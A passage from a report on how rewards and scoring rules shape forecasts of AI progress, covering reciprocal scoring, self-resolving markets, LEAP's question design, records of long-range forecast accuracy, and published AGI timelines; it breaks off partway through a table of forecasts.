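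The reciprocal and Brier groups were almost equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both did better than the unrewarded group. Participants also gave a full distribution for each question, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The reciprocal group's distributions were slightly worse than the Brier group's, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good.

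This is also good evidence that rewards can make forecasters more accurate. The groups had the same total prize money, and the random draw made their members similar, but they differed in whether a good forecast could win the money. Rewarding good forecasts lowered the median error by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, even though the prizes averaged only about $1.20 per person. Some of the improvement may have come from people knowing that someone would check their work.

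The study is much weaker evidence about forecasts of AI in 2040, because its questions resolved within a month. Today's oil price is a good forecast both of the price at the end of the month and of what superforecasters will say, but there is no such shortcut for predicting the arrival of a new technology. The superforecasters could also win a prize for being right about the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a reason to find the truth, which two teams predicting only each other would not have.

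Karger and colleagues also ran a tournament on questions whose answers nobody could check. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of several policies. The forecasters' estimates converged, and the researchers judged that the resulting policy recommendations held up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy because the forecasters were rewarded for agreeing. Comparing the recommendations with later research is a better test, but that research can only estimate what an untried policy would have done.

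### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also pay its traders without waiting for the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that works as follows:

1. The market opens with a starting probability.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and enters a new one.
3. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market will have 20 traders on average.
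4. The final trader's forecast takes the place of the real answer.
5. Each earlier trader gains or loses according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.
6. The last few traders, including the final one, get a flat fee instead.

Let r be the final forecast. For every $100 at stake, a trader who changes the forecast from a to b receives

Payment = $100 × [r × ln(b/a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))]

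If r were 100% or 0%, this would simply be the improvement in the log score. Suppose a market opens at 50% and, after several more traders, closes at 80%. Its first three traders would receive these payments:

| Trader | Change in the forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% to 60% | +$10.12 |
| Ben | 60% to 70% | +$6.58 |
| Chloe | 70% to 40% | −$30.91 |

The final trader's forecast is used in place of the outcome because that trader has seen every earlier forecast and has some information of their own. Suppose Ana believes the probability is 60%. She doesn't know whether later evidence will raise the final forecast to 80% or lower it to 40%, but she should expect it to average 60%. If she expected it to average 70%, she would already have a reason to believe 70%. Her expected payment is therefore the same as if the real event settled the market, and she does best by reporting the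 60% she believes.

The flat fee is meant to prevent manipulation. Someone who trades just before the end could otherwise exaggerate, mislead the final trader and profit from the result. If many people with their own information trade between a false report and the end, that report has little effect on the final forecast.

In the pandemic example, self-resolving markets also discourage the equilibrium that takes the least effort, in which every trader repeats the opening forecast of 50%. Nobody would improve on the forecast before theirs, so the payment formula would give them nothing. The market can also close within days, so it doesn't tie up traders' money for years.

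The case for these markets is still mostly theoretical. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the traders are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have independent information. They note that tests of related methods have been limited, with mixed results.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Neither reciprocal scoring nor a self-resolving market gives forecasters a reason to correct a mistake that all the others will keep making. Suppose the best evidence supports a 60% chance that an AI milestone will be reached by 2040, but everyone relies on the same faulty analysis and estimates 30%. One forecaster then finds the fault. The table shows that forecaster's expected penalty, excluding the part they can't control.

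| Report | Penalty if the real outcome settles the question | Penalty if the other team's median of 30% settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0 |

A forecaster who corrects the common mistake loses 0.09 under reciprocal scoring, the same amount they would lose under an ordinary Brier score for repeating it.

In LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that AI had solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. If LEAP had used reciprocal scoring, an expert who was 95% sure in 2025 would have scored best by reporting about 60%.

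Many forecasters also care about being right. Karger and colleagues include this in their model, where a forecaster gives weight A to the truth and weight B to the prize. The best report is then

Report = (A × own estimate + B × expected average of the others) / (A + B)

In the model, people have no reason to think that the others are biased, so they expect the others' average to equal their own estimate, and they report that estimate. But suppose someone's estimate is 80% and they expect the others to average 60%. If they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they report 65%. If they care nine times as much, they report 62%. A larger prize leads people to put in more effort, but it also leads those who disagree with the consensus to report numbers closer to it.

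Self-resolving markets can even magnify a shared mistake. Suppose a market opens at 50%, and an article gives a good reason to raise the forecast to 60%. Five traders have read the article, but each trades as if the earlier ones hadn't. Each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which takes the forecast to 88%. If the market closes there, the early traders profit from having moved the forecast toward 88%. Traders in an ordinary market could make the same mistake, but they would lose money if the event didn't happen.

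The proof rules this out by assuming that traders have independent information. People who forecast AI often read the same papers and charts of progress. Using bots as traders might make the problem worse, since Spiro found that the errors of leading AI models were highly correlated.

A forecaster who notices a mistake that other traders share can still gain by persuading them. In a self-resolving market, the forecaster could raise the forecast from 30% to 60%, publish their evidence and gain if later traders agree. This gives people a reason to share information they might keep to themselves in an ordinary tournament. But they would gain just as much from a convincing argument for a false conclusion.

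Karger and colleagues (2022) advise caution about rewards of this kind and suggest combining them with ordinary scoring. Forecasters would predict both the event and the other team's forecast. The organiser could score the prediction about the other team within days and the forecast of the event years later. A large gap between someone's two answers would also show that they think the other team is wrong, which reciprocal scoring alone would not reveal.

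### LEAP's question about rapid progress

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, shows how making a question scoreable can change the meaning of its answers. The survey described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the "moderate" one it is an effective collaborator. In the "rapid" scenario AI can match or surpass the best people in most fields. For example, it can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it.

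People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the researchers asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in a December 2030 survey. This gives the question a clear answer, but LEAP can't award accuracy prizes until that survey is done.

The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues described in their November 2025 report as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the discrepancy in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal then explained why it matters.

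Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. In titotal's example, the expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So the expert's belief of 23% becomes an answer of 36%.

LEAP, though, asked what share of the panellists would choose each answer, not how likely the panel was to reach a collective verdict. titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. LEAP scores such forecasts by squared error, so if rapid progress has a 23% chance, the best forecast is the probability-weighted average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, which is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. If LEAP used absolute error instead, the best forecast would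 be 13 people, or 23% of the panel, because that is the more likely result.

By the same reasoning, it is hard to work out what an expert who answered 23% believed. The table assumes that everyone understood the question and the scoring rule.

| Panellists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panellists choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Best answer for someone who believes 23% | Belief of someone who answers 23% |
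|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 4% |

Many experts probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of it described the scenarios. titotal reports that David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it. If most panellists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original description was close to what they meant, but nobody can tell how many did.

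The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question, which it can use to identify accurate experts, unlike a question about personal opinion. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panel's view may be more useful than an individual's. Even if a stubborn expert will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to know what he expects his colleagues to say. Karger also argued that the mistake doesn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence.

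titotal accepts that the mistake concerns only one of 18 questions, but replies that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely would answer 50%. So would one who thinks the panellists will choose at random between "rapid" and everything else. titotal would ask people directly for their probability of rapid progress, and then add questions about the panel that LEAP can score. This seems the better design, because readers mostly want to know what the experts think about AI, even if no one can score that answer.

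LEAP has continued to use its panel as the judge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP asked in its spring 2026 survey for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. The wording makes clear that the answer should be a probability, which removes one source of confusion. But the answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel, and few of today's panellists will live until 2100 to receive a prize.

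LEAP has also asked one question it will never score, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. It told panellists to give their true beliefs and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful and informative reasoning. Rewarding reasoning avoids the problems of predicting a panel, but a panellist can win with a well-argued forecast that turns out to be wrong.

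### Questions that settle sooner

A platform can also replace a distant question with related ones that resolve within a year or two. Forecasters then get ordinary accuracy prizes and learn from their mistakes, and they predict real events instead of one another's forecasts.

In the same 2026 survey, LEAP asked about a measure of AI ability from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the survey opened in April, the best figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. LEAP can score these forecasts about eight months after asking for them, instead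 of waiting until 2040.

It is hard to know how much a short-term result should change a forecast about a distant event. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and uses as an indicator whether AI can complete week-long tasks by the end of 2027. They think a Yes on the indicator is 90% likely if AGI will arrive by 2035. If a Yes is also 60% likely when AGI won't arrive by then, it should raise their AGI forecast only from 30% to 39%. If a Yes is just 10% likely when AGI won't arrive by then, it should raise the forecast to 79%. A platform can score the forecast about week-long tasks in 2027, but it can't yet check whether the forecaster was right to choose 60% or 10%.

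In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend using a group of indicators that are each strongly related to the distant event but only weakly related to each other. Two AI benchmarks that always rise together provide little more information than one. For forecasting whether AI will severely disrupt white-collar work by 2040, adding a measure of hiring to a coding benchmark would therefore provide more information than adding a second coding benchmark.

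Accurate short-term forecasts don't necessarily support the long-term views of the people who made them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at every task, by 2030. Their median forecasts for one year's progress on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But someone who expects such AI in 2060 could have made the same one-year forecasts. Indicators are most useful when people who expect powerful AI soon and people who expect it much later make different predictions about them, because the result then counts against one group's view.

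## Who has been accurate about AI and over long horizons?

Forecasters have attached probabilities to very few events more than ten years ahead, so there is little to score. Older long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast has no margin of error, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it was right.

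### Political forecasts over 25 years

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group about border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. They counted 15 of the 47 people as experts on nuclear weapons, and 9 of the 34 as experts on borders.

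Participants answered anonymously, spending about a minute on each country. The researchers treat such guesses as a baseline for measuring what better incentives could add. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
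| Nuclear status: 0% for every country | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: 0% for every question | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was less than half that of someone who predicted no change. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On questions about borders, experts did no better than the other forecasters, and errors grew with the horizon two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

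The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which were the only ones to change status. Tetlock and colleagues also show how one event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance to someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

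### Long questions on forecasting sites

The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyists' site without prizes or user rankings. Oddly, people scored better on distant events. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

This is probably because the distant questions were easier, which improves Brier scores at any time horizon. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the earlier ones were generally less accurate, as expected.

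Rethink Priorities studied 798 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The crowd's forecasts scored 0.151 when made less than a year ahead and about 0.17 at longer horizons (lower is better). But *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with a scorable forecast from five years before the answer. The crowd averaged 0.278 on those eight, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Eight questions are too few to show whether the crowd is generally that bad five years ahead.

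On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap seemed to grow with the horizon. A forecaster who learned from this record to lower their probabilities of change, especially for distant events, would have made less accurate forecasts about AI.

PredictionBook users who made more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153, while those who made only one averaged 0.245. The frequent forecasters seem to have been better from the start rather than to have improved with practice, since they averaged 0.153 on their first 50 predictions and 0.156 on their last 50. However, their later questions may have been harder, which could hide some improvement.

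### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The design gave them a reason to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so it addressed the problem of competitors keeping useful information to themselves.

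By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
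| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On climate technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

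In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and not only because they knew more about AI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

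### Other contests and surveys on AI

Forecasters made the same mistake in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, despite cash prizes. Open Philanthropy, which analysed the tournament, had expected the prizes to make forecasts more careful. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

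*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Hypermind and Metaculus differ in both their members and their rewards, so we can't tell from the contest which difference mattered.

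People who follow AI closely have made good forecasts one year ahead. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly readers it reached through X and its newsletter, for forecasts about the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
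| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

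OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave the forecasters some help. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which showed that progress was speeding up. The median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the final result before the announcement and slightly above it afterwards.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer.

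### LEAP's first results

In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. FrontierMath has a separate tier of harder problems, so the comparison is fair only if both figures refer to the same set. They probably do, because Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 40%, which matches the 40.7% Epoch AI recorded on the main set.

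AI reached 94% more than four years before 2030, already 19 points above the median forecast for that year. Reaching 94% only in 2030 wouldn't have been alarming, because a median forecast should turn out too low half the time.

The AI Digest survey's respondents did much better than LEAP's panel, even though LEAP chose its panel carefully and pays it, while most of the survey's respondents came from social media and a newsletter. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%. Todd, who joined LEAP in August, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The survey's respondents had a special interest in AI, though, and the survey gave them OpenAI's own score for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI's independent measurement.

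LEAP's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to judge. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI in November 2026.

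The expert's 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The timing was the bigger surprise. If f is the chance of success in one year and stays the same each year, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 60% chance over about 15 years means f is roughly 6%. Someone who reasoned this way would have been surprised to see one solution within 15 months, and even more surprised to see two. But a second solution adds less evidence than the first, because the same advances in AI probably made both possible.

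Others were more sceptical. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of doing so that year. A forecast of 5% scores 0.90 when the event happens.

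LEAP's coding forecast also looked too low almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the scores overstate the jump in ability.

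Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the institute that ran the 2022 tournament and runs LEAP, has said that he was "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities. He thinks documenting the underestimates is useful, but identifying experts whom people should trust would be much more useful. The institute is trying to find such experts through LEAP.

### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

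Todd compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a worse record. By August 2026, it had settled five well-known public predictions about AI and marked four wrong. Three of the four were company leaders' predictions about 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would become smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

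These accounts differ partly because they measure different things. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a modest error in timing. The ledger also selects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. Neither account compares probabilities that company leaders and forecasters gave for the same questions, so the ranking of company leaders is the least certain part of Todd's comparison.

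Todd also had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he reports his own mistakes in detail. In early 2025 he assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 trend, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain may be the start of a rapid rise.

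### Adoption and effects on society

Forecasts about the use of AI have been less consistently wrong. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the true figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

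Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Their forecasts have sometimes been too high, as with public concern in the AI Digest survey and computing power in the Metaculus tournament. Rosenberg considers the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk less clear than the evidence on capabilities.

Benchmarks may be a special case because AI developers work directly to raise the scores. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies have the job of improving results on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody can raise employment or productivity in the same way, because customers have to buy a system and reorganise their work around it.

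LEAP's main forecasts of adoption are still open. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of US work hours (about four times the starting level), use 7% of US electricity (about seven times), and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults (about two and a half times). We can't infer from the errors on FrontierMath whether these figures are too low.

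### Do rewards explain the errors?

Rewards probably don't explain why so many forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, because they did so under very different incentives. LEAP pays participants a fee and offers prizes for accuracy, the 2022 tournament encouraged participants to help one another, and Metaculus's AI tournament had cash prizes.

Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus forecasters reported probabilities that were too high on questions that can resolve Yes early. The same distortion on AI benchmark questions would have led people to overestimate progress rather than underestimate it. Metaculus's truncation of scores could have had some effect, since it gives people little reason to investigate an early breakthrough. But it can't explain the errors on LEAP, where most questions are about fixed dates.

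Company leaders have the worst incentives for accuracy, so they are a good test of how much incentives matter. They make their predictions outside any contest that rewards accuracy, and optimism helps them raise money and hire staff. Yet by Todd's account, their predictions came closest to what happened. They know about unreleased models and help decide what their companies build, which may matter more than any incentive to exaggerate. Their optimism may also have offset a tendency to underestimate AI that they share with everyone else.

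Rewards could still improve accuracy by getting forecasters to put in more effort. The median LEAP expert spends only seven to nine minutes on a question, and Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as "rushed". A forecaster in a hurry may take the current score and add a little. With more time, some might have plotted the trend, which would have helped on FrontierMath. But LEAP's superforecasters spend about twice as long and don't seem to have been more accurate about AI.

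The randomised experiment by Karger and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the effect of rewarding forecasters and the effect of choosing who forecasts. Rewarding accuracy reduced the median error by 0.19 standard deviations, and superforecasters beat the rewarded participants by a further 0.34. The superforecasters also had prizes and took about three times as long, so the 0.34 isn't purely a difference in skill. The questions were about the following month, and superforecasters are at their best on questions that short-term.

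### Other explanations

Expertise has helped with some forecasts but not others. AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI in 2022, but the thousand AI researchers who expected a major mathematical result to take until about 2054 forecast poorly. Tetlock's experts had an advantage on nuclear weapons and none on borders, so knowing a subject helps only if it contains patterns that carry over to the future. Knowing a benchmark well doesn't guarantee a good forecast either, since Epoch AI's reviewer knew how FrontierMath's problems were graded and still wrongly expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025.

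Superforecasters may instead rely on habits that work on other subjects. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence tournament used questions that would resolve soon, about events that question writers considered 10% to 90% likely. People who did well there had good reason to start from how often such events had happened before. On Metaculus, only 29% of yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes by late 2019, so scepticism was usually right there too. This explanation fits the 2022 tournament better than ignorance of AI does, because the superforecasters also expected less change than experts did in climate technology, and on that subject the superforecasters were closer to the truth.

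Selection affects every group in these comparisons. Good Judgment picked superforecasters for their results on geopolitics. The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expect that are likely to predict fast progress on a benchmark, and they will look skilled whenever progress is fast. Within that survey, however, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later, so the group's success doesn't seem to come only from expecting fast progress.

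Finally, there may be much less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because one surprise in AI affects many of them. For example, we could multiply the probabilities in the table to find how likely each group considered all four AI results together in the 2022 tournament, but only if the questions were independent.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent questions | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 to 1 |
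| Four questions that succeed or fail together as far as possible | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4 to 1 |

The results would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent, but by only about 4 to 1 if a single cause drove all four outcomes. The actual ratio is probably between these, since three of the questions concerned language models and two concerned mathematics.

The same problem applies to larger sets. If the forecasting errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions tell us about as much as

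n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 40 AI questions and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. Some of the experts whom Alexander interviewed doubt that there is anything wrong with how forecasters approach AI. A run of linked surprises is one way in which they could be right, although it becomes less convincing each year that forecasters err in the same direction.

This also makes it hard for the Forecasting Research Institute to identify trustworthy AI experts. If it picks the most accurate LEAP panellists of 2026, it may mostly get people who always expect fast progress and would forecast badly if progress slowed. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it was little help in choosing between those views.

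### Separating pay from people

To find out whether better pay attracts better forecasters or makes the same forecasters work harder, an organiser could vary the prize twice. The method would work as follows:

1. Invite AI experts and superforecasters, and mention a small accuracy prize in half of the invitations and a large one in the other half, at random.
2. Once people have accepted, randomly choose half of those who expected the small prize and raise it to the large one.
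3. Give everyone the same questions, with answers due within a year.

Suppose the average Brier scores came out like this:

| Prize in the invitation | Prize actually offered | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 0.20 |
| $50 | $200 | 0.18 |
| $200 | $200 | 0.15 |

The forecasters in the first two rows are the same kind of people, so the larger prize improved their forecasts by 0.02. The prize is the same in the last two rows, so the further improvement of 0.03 came from the people whom the larger prize attracted. Comparing a platform that offers a small prize with one that offers a large prize would show only the total improvement of 0.05.

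Linked questions are less of a problem here than in a comparison between experts and superforecasters. Random assignment should give each row a similar mix of optimists and sceptics, so a sudden advance in AI would affect all the rows about equally.

Testing the other explanations requires a wider range of questions. An organiser could ask both groups about AI benchmarks, the adoption of AI, and other technologies such as batteries. If experts have an advantage because of what they know, AI experts should lose it on questions about batteries. If superforecasters are cautious about change, they should predict too little change on AI benchmarks and do well on questions where little changes. If the recent rankings mostly reflect one burst of AI progress, they should change when progress slows, so the organiser would have to repeat the exercise for several years.

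LEAP asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, and it will run for a few more years. But it pays each group a different fee, so differences between their forecasts could reflect pay as well as who is in each group. LEAP could randomly vary the accuracy prizes within each group at little extra cost, and the questions about the end of each year would give results within months.

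## How do rewards shape published forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone?

Published forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people run from 2027 to 2050. They come from volunteers, traders, paid panellists, researchers who want AI development to slow down, and people who run or invest in AI companies. Each group has something different to gain. But the forecasts also concern different milestones, so the spread in dates overstates how much rewards could matter.

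### The main forecasts in late 2026

Metaculus has run two questions about general AI since 2020. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both require a single system to pass a list of tests. For the harder question, the system must withstand difficult questions from judges in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio, and assemble a complicated model car. In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the harder question's criteria, but its users trade with play money.

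Real-money markets also cover AGI. TechBullion (2026) reported that in January 2026, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and Polymarket's traders gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2027.

LEAP, which pays its panellists for each survey, asked about AGI in its eighth survey in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

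The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It forecasts two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" once it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors expect the first milestone in 2027 and give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

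Company leaders have also predicted early dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital went further in the latest edition of his yearly *State of AI Report*. Its final prediction for the next 12 months is simply "AGI 2027", according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

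| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Who answers | What they gain or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Passes the easier tests | September 2027 | About 1,800 volunteers | A few points |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Passes the harder tests | November 2030 | About 1,900 volunteers | A few points |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Passes the harder tests | 2036 (an average) | 23 traders | Play money |
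| Kalshi, January 2026 | OpenAI achieves AGI | 40% by 2030 | Traders | Their own dollars |
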